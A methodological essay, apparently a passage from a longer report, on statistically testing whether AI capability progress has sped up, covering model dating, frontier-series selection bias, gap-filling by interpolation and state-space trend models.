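Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and they rank the top models differently. The summaries on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a staff page, give these values for September 2026:

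| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

A 2026 version of the index scores each model on four axes, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does. However, its data include human test-takers, which probably favours the four axes because people tend to find puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and GPQA hard, while many models show the opposite pattern.

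The extra axes are difficult to estimate from a sparse table. With only 6% of the cells filled, repeated runs of the four-axis version produced different axes until its developers added assumptions. One assumption was that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, and that the improvement is larger when the gap between releases is longer. This is reasonable for ranking models but a problem for a break test, because it pulls the estimates for models with few scores towards a steady rate of progress.

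The main reply to the objection is that one number predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single-scale predictions have an average R² of 0.81. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations, each scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning that they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. A standard test for the number of underlying factors found only one.

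Zhu then predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

This is good evidence that one number can rank models, but much weaker evidence that different skills change pace together. Skills that have all improved over time will be correlated across models from different years, even if they sped up at different dates. Zhu found that the main factor follows release date, with an R² of 0.505. Removing the effect of release date reduced this factor's share of the common variation from 75% to 60%, but the drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A break test needs evidence about what remains after the trend is removed,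 and 96 configurations don't provide much of it.

### A break in one skill

The ECI behaves roughly like a weighted average of several skills, so a break that affects only one of them looks smaller in the index. Suppose four skills have equal weight and each improves by 10 points a year. If progress in mathematics doubles to 20 points a year, the index goes from rising 10 points a year to rising 12.5. That change is a quarter as large as the change in mathematics, so with the same noise, detecting it takes about 16 times as many readings. If progress in mathematics instead jumps to 50 points a year, the index rises 20 points a year, the same as if all four skills had doubled their pace.

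The index can also change slope when no skill has changed pace. Suppose mathematics improves by 10 points a year and coding by 20, and mathematics has 80% of the weight. The index rises by 12 points a year. If evaluators then add coding benchmarks until the weights are equal, it rises by 15 points a year. If the two skills are at the same level when the weights change, the index changes slope without jumping.

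The weights depend partly on how test material is divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in their fit. Testing the mathematics and software engineering indexes alongside the general one can help show whether a bend is widespread or comes from one skill.

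## Which models and which dates should form the series?

A capability score determines a model's vertical position on the graph, but the analyst still has to choose the model's date and decide whether to include it in the series. The analyst makes both decisions before filling any gaps, because these choices determine where the gaps are.

### Choosing the date

A model can have at least four dates: the end of its training, its announcement, the first day the public can use it, and the day someone publishes a test result. The announcement and public access often fall on the same day, but for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview they were months apart.

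| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected partners access |
| 8 May | METR publishes a time horizon for an early version |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public |

Anthropic gives no date for the end of training and never put the Preview itself on general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the April version as much stronger than an early internal checkpoint, so training probably continued after 24 February.

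The first and last dates are 105 days apart. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 15.5 ECI points a year since April 2024. At that pace, it gains 4.4 points in 105 days. The choice of date can have a much larger effect on a slope at the end of the series. If a developer's previous model came out on 1 January and the new one scores 6 points higher, the pace between them is 41 points a year if the new model is dated 24 February, 23 if it is dated 7 April, and 14 if it is dated 9 June.

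Much of this problem comes from mixing release dates with internal-use dates. Anthropic's earlier models were presumably also used internally before their release, so using the internal date for only the newest model makes the last interval too short. If every model's date moves back by the same number of days, the slopes stay the same and only the break date shifts.

Even using the same kind of date for every model can create a break if the delay between two kinds of date changes. Suppose developers used to release models four months after first using them internally, and over one year they cut this delay to one month. Twelve months of internal progress then reaches the public in nine months, so the release-date series rises 33% faster over those nine months.

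The best date depends on the purpose of the test. The date when internal use began is the most relevant to whether AI is speeding up AI research, but developers rarely publish it. The date of public access suits questions about what people can use, and analysts can usually find it.

Publication dates of test results are a poor choice for a trend, because evaluators don't test models in order of release. METR added DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, to its page in June 2025, ten weeks after adding OpenAI's o3. A series in publication order would fall from o3's time horizon of 91 minutes to DeepSeek-V3's 18. Publication dates still matter for measuring detection delay, since a statistical test cannot use a result before it is published.

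The date should also be the release date of the version tested. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) dates each model by the first day developers could call the tested version through a public interface. Dating METR's result for the early Mythos Preview to 7 April would break this rule, because partners received a stronger version than the one METR tested.

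### Calendar time or release order?

A test that assumes evenly spaced readings uses only the order of the releases, so it measures progress per release instead of per month. In this example, capability rises by exactly one point a month, but releases become more frequent after month 18.

| Release | Month | Score | Gain since last release | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | | |
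| 2 | 6 | 106 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 112 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 18 | 118 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 122 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 24 | 124 | 2 | 1 |

The scores form a straight line when plotted against calendar date, but the slope drops by two-thirds at the fourth release when they are plotted in release order. A test on the release-order series would therefore falsely detect a slowdown.

Release order can also hide a change. On the ECI, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.77 points after 352 days, and GPT-4 Turbo then beat Claude 3 Opus by 0.68 points after 40 days. The two steps look nearly equal in release order, but the gain per day was almost eight times as large in the second. The analyst needs calendar time to measure the pace of progress, though release order can be used to test whether each new model brings a larger improvement than the last.

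### All models, flagships or record-holders

Keeping all models uses the most data, but it mixes products built for different purposes. Between 14 and 16 April 2025, OpenAI released five models with ECI scores from 130.5 (the small GPT-4.1 nano) to 146.8 (o3), a difference equal to about a year of frontier progress. If developers start releasing more small models, the average falls even when their best models keep improving at the same rate.

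A series of flagships avoids most of this. Epoch AI's version keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. Disappointing flagships stay in the series, such as GPT-4.5, which scored 137.2 in February 2025, five points below o1 from two months earlier. But developers choose the names, so a developer that saves a new number for unusually good models makes the series depend partly on the scores. The analyst must also decide whether a separate line such as OpenAI's o-series counts.

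The frontier series keeps a model only if it scored higher than every earlier one. This reduced Epoch AI's 149 models to 17. If the 149 scores had been random draws with no trend, we would expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/149, or 5.6, records. Finding 17 is strong evidence that capability was rising, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the pace changed.

The choice of date affects which model holds a record. On 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. If models are dated by announcement, Opus 4.7 cannot enter a frontier series of Anthropic's models. Opus 4.7 could set a record in a series limited to public models, which would exclude Mythos Preview.

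### How the frontier series creates its own trend

The best of many models tends to lie further above the average than the best of a few. Suppose n models come out at about the same time, and their abilities scatter independently around the trend in a normal distribution. The best one is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With φ as the normal density, the expected maximum in standard deviations is

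E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

| Number of models | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the trend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 2.16 |

Increasing the number of releases from 5 to 10 therefore raises the frontier by 0.38 standard deviations, even though the average model is no better. If the standard deviation is 5 ECI points, the frontier rises by 1.9 points.

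A single doubling of the number of releases makes the frontier jump. If the number instead starts doubling every year, the frontier gains an extra 1.9 points in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. When the underlying trend is 8 points a year, these gains look like an acceleration of about a fifth.

This is less of a concern for recent years. Epoch AI's table has 7 models from 2022, 35 from 2023, 50 from 2024 and 55 from 2025. On the same assumptions, the increase from 7 to 35 raises the expected maximum by about 0.75 standard deviations, the next increase by 0.14 and the last by 0.04. Most of the bias falls in the earlier years, where it would make progress look faster and an acceleration in 2024 harder to detect. The calculation is rough because many of these models were too small to set a record.

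A more serious example comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested 18 models on teamwork tasks. Six set a new best, and the best score rose from 19.1 for a model from August 2025 to 82.2 for one from October 2026. But 13 of the 18 models came out in September or October 2026. Even with no progress, going from 5 models to 18 in those two months would raise the expected maximum by 0.66 standard deviations. Wu and colleagues say their line does not show the history of the field, because they tested only current models.

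### Picking the luckiest score

The frontier series also tends to include models whose measurement errors were favourable. Suppose true abilities vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points, and independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the highest of ten is on average 7.7 points above the trend. Measurement error accounts for 9/25 of the variance and therefore 9/25 of that lead, or 2.8 points. If an evaluator retested the top model, its score would fall by 2.8 points on average.

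A constant overestimate would not bend the series, but the noise changes over time. If the noise grew from 1 point to 3, the expected maximum of ten would rise by 1.3 points. This could happen at the recent end of the series, where new models have few scores. Over a longer period the noise may have fallen instead, since Epoch AI's intervals for GPT-4 and other early models are much wider than those for most later ones.

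Using each model's best setting adds another maximum. Anthropic's acceleration test uses the thinking and effort settings that give each model its highest AECI. Opus 4.7 added an effort level, according to Axios. If the settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of four scores will be, on average, 0.18 standard deviations of the noise above the highest of three. Wu and colleagues also plot each model at its best setting, but they ran only 6 of the 18 models at high effort.

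When two models have similar scores, noise alone can determine which enters the series. Anthropic estimates Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 on the AECI, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, Opus 5 would have about a 60% chance of being the more capable model. A strict running maximum would add Opus 5, but Anthropic calls the two statistically indistinguishable and leaves Opus 5 out of the frontier series, so Anthropic's slope ratio does not change.

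Another weakness of a frontier series is that it leaves out periods without a new record, which are also evidence about the pace of progress. If the last record dates from January and no model has beaten it by December, the series ends in January and a line fitted to it shows no slowdown.

### Why use the frontier series at all?

If more releases make the best available model better, someone worried about what AI can do should count that improvement rather than treat it as bias. But it would be a mistake to interpret it as faster progress by the average developer or as evidence of a new research method.

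The frontier series is also less sensitive to missing models. If an evaluator skips fifty weak models, an average over all models may change a great deal, but the frontier stays the same. The evaluator still has to test the models that set records, but these usually get the most attention. In Epoch AI's extended data, models from before 2023 could be included with only three benchmark scores, but every model at the frontier had at least four.

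The maximum score is less precise than the average. With ten comparable models, the average has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations, while the maximum has a standard error of 0.59. But averaging over all released models also has problems, because small and large models are not comparable.

A flagship series that takes a fixed number of models from each developer each year has roughly the same number of models every year. If its slope changes at the same date as the frontier series, an increase in releases is unlikely to explain the change. If only the frontier series changes slope, the analyst should check the number of releases and the size of the errors before concluding that the pace of progress changed.

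### Aligning several series

Series for different benchmarks often share dates, because one model can have scores on many benchmarks, but series for different developers rarely do. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's 2025 models have ten release dates and Anthropic's have six, with only 5 August in common. The table has releases from both developers in 4 of the 12 months and in all four quarters.

An analyst can keep only the dates that both series share, keep every date and leave the missing scores blank, or group the dates into periods. In this invented example, each reading is the number of points above a known trend, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and both series jump by 4 points after month 6.

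| Month | Series X | Series Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | |
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 4 | |
| 8 | | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | |
| 11 | 5 | 3 |

The joint statistic adds the two series' changes, measured in standard errors, and divides the sum by √2. If every date is kept, the best split is between months 5 and 7. Series X rises from 0 to 4, which is 2.45 standard errors, and series Y rises from −0.5 to 4, which is 2.25. The joint statistic is therefore 3.32.

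| Method | Readings used | Largest joint statistic | Estimated break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dates only | 4 | 2.25 | Between months 5 and 11 |
| Every date, with empty cells | 10 | 3.32 | Between months 5 and 7 |
| Calendar quarters | 10 | 3.32 | Between the second and third quarters |
| Quarters starting one month later | 10 | 2.82 | After the quarter covering months 5 to 7 |

Keeping only shared dates discards six of the ten readings and leaves a six-month window for the break. It also leaves one candidate date, so the threshold is 1.96. The full data have six possible splits, and searching them all requires a cautious threshold of about 2.64. The full-data statistic of 3.32 still exceeds that threshold, and by a wider margin than in the shared-date test.

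The quarterly results weight each average by its number of readings. Averaging by calendar quarter does no harm here because the break happens to fall on a boundary between quarters. When the quarters start a month later, one of them averages series X's readings of 0 and 4 to 2. The jump then looks like a gradual rise, the test statistic falls, and the estimated break date is too late.

### How wide should the periods be?

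Wider periods give smoother averages and fewer empty cells, but they make the date of a break less precise. Suppose a series has 24 monthly readings, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a jump near the middle of a period in the second year.

| Period | Noise in each average | Share of the original test statistic retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 months | 0.58 | 92% |
| 6 months | 0.41 | 77% |

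Averaging reduces the noise but does not increase power, because there are fewer averages to test. With six-month periods, the expected statistic is 23% lower, and making up the loss would take about 1.7 times as many readings. The analyst can also date the break only to within about six months.

Release frequency limits how narrow the periods can be. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the time between developers' successive improvements to their own best scores on 20 benchmarks from Epoch AI's archive. They did this to set the reporting delay in a simulation.

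| Developer | Median months between improvements | Mean months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 |

One developer's improvements on one benchmark come about three to five months apart on average, so roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the months in a monthly series would be empty. Quarters are a more natural starting point, although some would still be empty. The true gaps are probably longer, because Dave and colleagues dropped cases with fewer than two improvements and ended the data for three saturated benchmarks at each one's last overall record. Meta's mean gap is less certain because Meta has results on only 9 of the 20 benchmarks.

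### A shared break can look staggered

Suppose a new training method becomes available to two developers on 1 January and adds 6 points to the score of any model they release from then on. Developer A releases models on 10 December and 20 January. Developer B releases models on 15 November and 10 June. A's series jumps in January and B's in June, so B seems to have copied A's method almost five months later.

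A's break could have happened between 10 December and 20 January, and B's between 15 November and 10 June. These intervals overlap, so one shared date could explain both series, and the data do not show that B lagged A. A March release from B without the 6-point gain would be evidence of a real lag.

Differences in release frequency make such patterns common. If improvements came at regular intervals equal to the medians above, a break at a random time would take an average of 1.3 months to appear in OpenAI's series and 2.4 months in Meta's. A change in slope would take longer to show. Carrying a developer's last score forward until its next release would make it look as if nothing had changed in the meantime.

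## What does filling the gaps do to the test?

Many changepoint programs accept only a series with a value for every day, month or quarter. To use them, analysts fill in the empty periods, and the test treats the filled-in values as actual measurements. Epoch AI prepared four versions of each of its capability series, two of which have a value for every day. One repeats the best score so far until a model beats it, and the other follows a straight line from each record to the next.

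### Carrying the last score forward

Carrying the last score forward assumes that the true value stays the same between releases. If the series represents the best model the public can use, this is true by definition. If it represents what developers can build, the filled values become more outdated the longer the next release takes.

Suppose capability rises by one point a month. The carried-forward score is on average 3 points behind the trend with a release every six months, and 1 point behind with a release every two months. If developers switch from six-month to two-month gaps, the series therefore rises by 2 points relative to the trend, even though the pace of progress hasn't changed. Epoch AI's interpolated version avoids this effect.

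A carried-forward value has the same variance as the score it copies, but it also repeats that score's error. If a model scores 3 points too high by luck, the series stays 3 points too high every day until the next release, which can look like a period of higher capability.

### Drawing a straight line

Linear interpolation assumes steady progress between releases. Let A and B be two successive readings with independent errors of variance σ². A filled value at fraction w of the gap is (1 − w)A + wB, so its error has variance

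((1 − w)² + w²) × σ²

Suppose a missing score is filled by linear interpolation between two readings whose errors are independent and have variance σ². A fraction w of the way across the gap, the filled score has error variance ((1 − w)² + w²)σ². This is σ² at either end, 0.625σ² a quarter of the way across and 0.5σ² at the midpoint, because errors partly cancel when two readings are averaged. The average over the whole gap is two-thirds of σ², since (1 − w)² and w² each average one-third. If the errors have a positive correlation ρ, the variance gains an extra term, 2w(1 − w)ρσ², and falls by less.

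The filled series therefore varies less between releases than at them. *Periodic Properties of Interpolated Time Series* (Dezhbakhsh and Levy, 1994) derives this pattern for yearly data converted to quarterly data. The variance in the one observed quarter of each year was up to twice that in the filled quarters. If the early years of a record are interpolated and the later years are complete, the average variance rises by half at the changeover, even if the noise itself stays the same.

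Interpolation also makes neighbouring values resemble each other. The interpolated midpoint of a gap has a correlation of 0.71 with the reading at either end, even if the two readings are independent. In all of Dezhbakhsh and Levy's examples, the interpolated series had higher autocorrelations than the originals. This dependence between errors makes false alarms more likely.

### Seventeen readings become 1,460

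The most serious problem with both methods is that they inflate the apparent sample size. Filling in daily values over four years would turn the 17 readings in Epoch AI's frontier series into about 1,460.

A program that treats the daily values as independent calculates the standard error of their average as σ/√1,460, or 0.026σ. The values come from only 17 readings, so if the readings are equally spaced, the correct standard error is σ/√17, or 0.243σ, and the program's result is about nine times too small. With interpolation it is about eleven times too small, because the filled values also vary less.

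If the standard error of a difference shrinks by the same factor of nine, a threshold of 1.96 standard errors is really only 0.21. A test at one date fixed in advance would then raise a false alarm about 83% of the time instead of 5%.

The usual repair is to replace the variance in the formula with the long-run variance, which adds twice the sum of all the autocovariances:

long-run variance = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

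Here γ₀ is the variance and γₖ is the covariance between values k days apart. With equal gaps of 86 days and carried-forward scores, γₖ averages σ²(1 − k/86) up to 86 days and is zero after that. The sum is 86σ². Dividing by 1,460 and taking the square root gives σ/√17, the correct answer.

In practice the analyst has to estimate the autocovariances and decide how many to include. A common default includes 4 × (N/100)^(2/9), where N is the number of values, and gives less weight to those at longer lags. For 1,460 values the formula gives seven days, far less than the 86-day gap. The estimated long-run variance is then about 7.8σ² instead of 86σ². The standard error is still 3.3 times too small, and the false-alarm rate at a fixed date is about 56%.

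Including more autocovariances removes most of this bias but makes the estimate very noisy. Fitting a bent line with an unknown break date to 17 readings uses four parameters and leaves 13 degrees of freedom. Even with independent errors, the estimated variance would have a standard error of about 39%. If the analyst estimates the variance around a straight line instead, a real break inflates the estimate and becomes harder to detect.

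Unequal gaps reduce the information further. GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days, so carrying its score forward turned one score into 352 daily values, while a record that lasted a week produced only seven. If one of 17 scores fills 352 of the 1,460 days, the average is no more precise than an average of 10.6 equally weighted scores.

The inflated count also affects methods that never report a standard error. One of the curves that Epoch AI fits is a line that bends only if the bend improves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances the quality of a fit against its number of parameters:

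BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n the number of values and k the number of parameters. To pass the test, a bend that adds two parameters has to reduce RSS by 28% when n is 17 but by only 1% when n is 1,460, so almost any small fluctuation in a daily series passes.

Epoch AI's overall comparison is less exposed to this problem. It ranks eight curves by how well they predict later data, and its main conclusions were the same for the filled and unfilled versions. To check whether a ranking is stable, Epoch AI drops single models from the unfilled series. For the daily series, it drops continuous blocks of 10% of the days, because dropping a single day would change almost nothing when the neighbouring days hold nearly the same value.

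Similar distortions occur in other tests. *On the Size Distortion from Linearly Interpolating Low-frequency Series for Cointegration Tests* (2014) found that interpolation substantially distorted the false-alarm rates of tests for whether series share a long-run path. Its results generally do not support interpolation when the analyst can aggregate the data or use a test modified for mixed frequencies.

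### When the break falls inside a gap

Suppose a developer's capability jumps by 6 points in month 7, but its models come out in months 0, 3, 6, 12, 15 and 18. The table shows the months around the jump, without noise.

| Month | True level | Carried forward | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (release) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
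| 12 (release) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Carrying the last score forward moves the jump to month 12, five months late. Interpolation turns the jump into a steady climb that starts before the jump happened. On the interpolated scores, a test for a jump would date it near month 9, while a test for slope changes would find one bend in month 6 and another in month 12. The actual readings show only that the change came after month 6 and no later than month 12.

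Interpolation distorts a change in slope in a different way. Suppose the score rises by 1 point a month until month 8 and by 2 points a month after that, with releases in months 0, 6, 12 and 18. The readings are 0, 6, 16 and 28. The interpolated values rise by 1 point a month up to month 6, by 1.67 up to month 12 and by 2 after that, so one bend becomes two smaller ones. A bent line fitted to only the four actual readings puts the bend in the right place, because the line through the first two readings crosses the line through the last two at month 8.

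Interpolation also uses information from the future. In the table, the interpolated value for month 9 is 3, but nobody could have calculated it before the release in month 12. If a test sounds an alarm at 3 points, the alarm would sound in month 9 in a retrospective study, but not until month 12 in live monitoring. Forecast comparisons have the same problem if the analyst interpolates before splitting the data into training and test periods. Carrying scores forward avoids this problem because it uses only past scores.

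### Predicting the missing scores

Carrying forward and interpolation fill each gap using only scores from the same series. Statistical imputation can instead estimate a missing score from the model's results on other benchmarks, for example by regression. This assumes that the benchmarks are related in the same way for models that have the score and models that lack it.

Single imputation fills each missing cell with one prediction. The predictions lie on the regression line, so they scatter less than real scores. If two benchmarks are standardized to a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8, predictions of one from the other have a variance of only 0.64 and a correlation of 1 with the scores used to make them. If half the scores on the second benchmark are predictions, the overall correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.88. Adding random noise of the right size to each prediction brings the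 correlation back to 0.8, but the test still counts every filled cell as an observation.

Filling the gaps can dominate the test result when 81% of the table's cells are empty. A capability scale such as the ECI gives each model one number, which an analyst could use to predict all of that model's missing scores. Most of the 38 columns would then be mostly rescaled copies of the same series. If that series has a test statistic of 1.5, combining 38 copies as if they were independent gives a joint statistic of 1.5 × √38, or about 9.2.

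The equation used for the predictions can also hide a break. Suppose scores on a benchmark jump by 5 points, but only one in five models released afterwards has a real score, and the analyst fills in the other scores from the trend before the jump. The average jump in the filled series is then 1 point.

Multiple imputation tries to keep the uncertainty about the missing scores. The analyst draws each missing score at random from its range of plausible values, completes the table in this way m times, and analyses every version. A formula due to Rubin combines the results. The best estimate is the average over the m versions, and its variance is

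T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the average squared standard error within a completed table, and B is the variance of the estimates between tables. If 20 completed tables give an average slope change of 4 points a year, with W equal to 1 and B equal to 4, the combined variance is 5.2 and the standard error is 2.28. The change is then only 1.75 standard errors from zero, whereas a single table with the same slope change and a standard error of 1 would put it 4 standard errors from zero.

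Multiple imputation is much better than single imputation, but a break test needs extra care. Rubin's formula suits an estimate at a date chosen in advance, but it does not directly apply to the largest statistic over many dates, which needs a threshold from simulation. The draws must also allow for a possible break, because draws around a straight trend pull every completed table towards that trend. The analyst also has to draw all of one model's missing scores together, because separate draws would lose the model-specific deviation and make the benchmarks look more independent than they are. A state-space model avoids filling the gaps, because the Kalman filter can update its estimate from whichever scores exist.

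### Filling several series at once

A joint test also requires an estimate of how strongly the series are correlated, and filling the gaps can badly distort that estimate. The best-known example is the Epps effect in finance. *Comovements in Stock Prices in the Very Short Run* (Epps, 1979) found that the correlations between price changes of companies in one industry fell as the measuring interval became shorter.

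Carrying prices forward can produce the Epps effect. Two shares rarely trade at the same moment, so on a fine time grid one carried-forward price changes while the other stays flat. The product of the two changes is therefore zero in nearly every interval, even if the underlying values move together. *Compensating asynchrony effects in the calculation of financial correlations* (2009) found that these differences in trading times can be a major cause of the effect, especially for shares that trade less often.

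Hayashi and Yoshida (2005), in *On covariance estimation of non-synchronously observed diffusion processes*, calculated the size of this bias for two correlated random walks in continuous time, observed at independent random moments. When the grid step is small, the measured covariance shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to it. If both series have the same average gap between readings and the record is long, the share of the correlation that survives at any grid step is

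1 − (1 − e^(−x)) / x, where x = grid step / average gap

Consider two developers whose capabilities have a true correlation of 0.8 and who each release a model every 90 days on average.

| Grid step | Share that survives | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% | 0.004 |
| 30 days | 15% | 0.12 |
| 90 days | 37% | 0.29 |
| 365 days | 76% | 0.61 |

An analyst who measured the correlation from daily changes would wrongly conclude that the developers' errors were independent. This mistake leads to false alarms in a joint test, because correlated series carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

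Hayashi and Yoshida's solution uses only the original readings. It takes the change between each pair of successive readings in one series, multiplies it by every change in the other series whose time interval overlaps, and adds up the products. In this example the scores are points above a known trend:

| Series | Interval | Change |
|---|---|---|
| X | Months 0 to 4 | 3 |
| X | Months 4 to 10 | 2 |
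| Y | Months 0 to 6 | 4 |
| Y | Months 6 to 10 | 1 |

Three pairs of intervals overlap, and the sum is 3 × 4 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 22. On a monthly grid with carried-forward scores, the two series change together only in month 10, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. The estimator works because the parts of the changes that do not overlap in time are unrelated, so they contribute nothing on average.

The Hayashi–Yoshida estimator has limits that matter for AI data. *Detecting discrete processes with the Epps effect* (2020) notes that the estimator cannot account for one series leading another, so it would miss much of the connection if one developer adopted another's method six months later. *Revisiting the Epps effect using volume time averaging* (2019) still found a slight Epps effect when it applied the estimator to real trading data. The estimator also assumes that observation times are unrelated to the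 values. In AI data they can be related, because developers may delay a release until a model is good enough, and a frontier series includes a model only if it sets a record.

Linear interpolation weakens correlations too. *Comparison of correlation analysis techniques for irregularly sampled time series* (Rehfeld, Marwan and colleagues, 2011) tested it on simulated records like those climate researchers obtain from caves. One series drove another with a coupling strength of 0.5. When one series was sampled almost regularly and the other very irregularly, interpolation underestimated the coupling strength by 30%. It also overestimated autocorrelation.

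Rehfeld and colleagues got better results from a kernel method, which leaves the gaps unfilled. To estimate the correlation at a given time lag, it averages the products of all pairs of readings, giving the most weight to pairs whose separation is close to that lag. In the same experiment, its estimate of the coupling strength was only 8% too low. For highly irregular data, its typical error was 40% smaller than with interpolation for autocorrelation and 60% smaller for correlation between series. On real cave records, the two methods gave similar correlations between sites, probably because the shared climate variations were slow compared with the gaps. An AI series with 17 readings has far fewer pairs to average than these records, so the kernel method's advantage could be smaller.

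Filling can also make unrelated series look connected. Suppose two independent series each have 17 readings on the same dates and, by chance, a correlation of 0.3, which is about 1.2 standard errors from zero. If the gaps are equal and an analyst fills them by carrying each reading forward, the correlation stays at 0.3, but calculating the standard error from all 1,460 daily values puts it 11.5 standard errors from zero. Interpolation also makes both lines bend on the same release dates, and these bends can show up as shared breaks in a joint test.

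### A precedent from unemployment statistics

Economists have argued for decades over whether filled data created a historical break. Official-looking figures showed that US unemployment fluctuated much less after the Second World War than before 1930, which many took as evidence that economic policy had improved. Romer (1986), in *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data*, argued that most of the change came from how the economist Stanley Lebergott had constructed the early figures.

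The main source for those years was a census every ten years. Lebergott interpolated the share of people in the labour force between censuses, estimated employment separately, and took unemployment as the difference. But people leave the labour force in recessions. If the labour force falls from 100 to 99 while employment falls from 95 to 92, unemployment rises from 5% to 7.1%, but it appears to rise to 8% if the interpolated labour force stays at 100. Lebergott's employment estimates added a larger error, because he assumed that employment in several industries rose and fell as much as output. In Romer's reconstruction, this second error accounted for about 70% of the exaggerated swings.

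Romer degraded the postwar data by applying Lebergott's methods to it, pretending that good figures existed only at census dates, because she could not improve the old data enough for a fair comparison. She did this five times, each with different imaginary census years. Lebergott's series for 1900 to 1930 was about 50% more volatile than the actual postwar series, but the reconstructed postwar series were only about 10% less volatile than Lebergott's.

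Dezhbakhsh and Levy (2026), in *Interpolation and Prewar-Postwar Output Volatility and Shock-Persistence Debate*, dispute the wider argument that interpolation made prewar data too volatile. They calculated its effect on five common types of time series, and it lowered volatility in all of them. For a random walk with one real value every ten years, interpolation cuts the variance of yearly changes to a tenth of its true value. It also makes shocks look more lasting. The variance of ten-year changes, divided by ten times the variance of one-year changes, rises from 1 to 6.7. On this account, volatility fell more after the war than the published data suggest.

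The two results are compatible, at least for unemployment, because Dezhbakhsh and Levy analysed series that are themselves interpolated, whereas Lebergott calculated unemployment by subtracting estimated employment from the estimated labour force. Smoothing the labour force removed a movement that would have offset part of the fall in employment. The same could happen with AI data if an analyst interpolated one series and subtracted it from another, for example to measure the gap between two developers.

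Romer's method would also work as a check on AI series. An analyst who finds a break in filled data could delete recent releases at random until they are as sparse as the early ones, fill both periods in the same way and run the test again. If the break usually disappears, the change in release frequency may have caused it, although the smaller sample also makes the test less likely to detect a real break.

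### When filling does no harm

Filling the gaps in a line on a graph is harmless as long as the measured scores are marked. Carrying the last value forward is also the right way to answer a question such as "What was the best public score on 1 June?", because the best score stays the same until the next record.

Filling the gaps can also be useful for giving each period equal weight. Suppose a forecast is off by 1 point for a model that holds the record for five months, and by 4 points for each of three models released in the following month. The average error is 3.25 points per release, but 1.5 points over the six months. One of Epoch AI's methods for scoring forecasts interpolates daily values so that busy months do not dominate the result. The daily values change the weights in the average, but no standard error depends on how many there are.

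## How does a state-space model use incomplete data, and how is a break tested in it?

A state-space model leaves missing scores blank. It treats capability as a hidden trend that keeps changing between releases, and each score as a noisy measurement of that trend on one date. A long gap makes the estimate of the trend less certain but adds no data, so 17 models are not counted as 1,460 observations.

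### How the trend crosses a gap

Statisticians call the hidden quantities the state. Here the state consists of a level, which is the height of the trend on a given date, and a slope, which is the pace of progress on that date. If the next release comes D months later, then

new level = old level + D × old slope + level noise

new slope = old slope + slope noise

The noise lets the pace of progress drift. Suppose small independent shocks hit the slope all the time and add s² to its variance every month. Over a gap of D months, they produce

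variance of the slope noise = s² × D

variance of the level noise = s² × D³/3

covariance of the two = s² × D²/2

The level accumulates every change in the slope, and earlier changes affect it for longer, so its variance grows with the cube of the gap. A 12-month gap adds 4 times as much slope variance as a 3-month gap, but 64 times as much level variance. *Smoothing splines with some discontinuities* (Pelagatti, Maranzano and Gatto Ronchieri, 2026) uses these formulas for irregularly spaced data. The resulting trend is a cubic smoothing spline, a standard flexible curve. If s is zero, the trend is a straight line.

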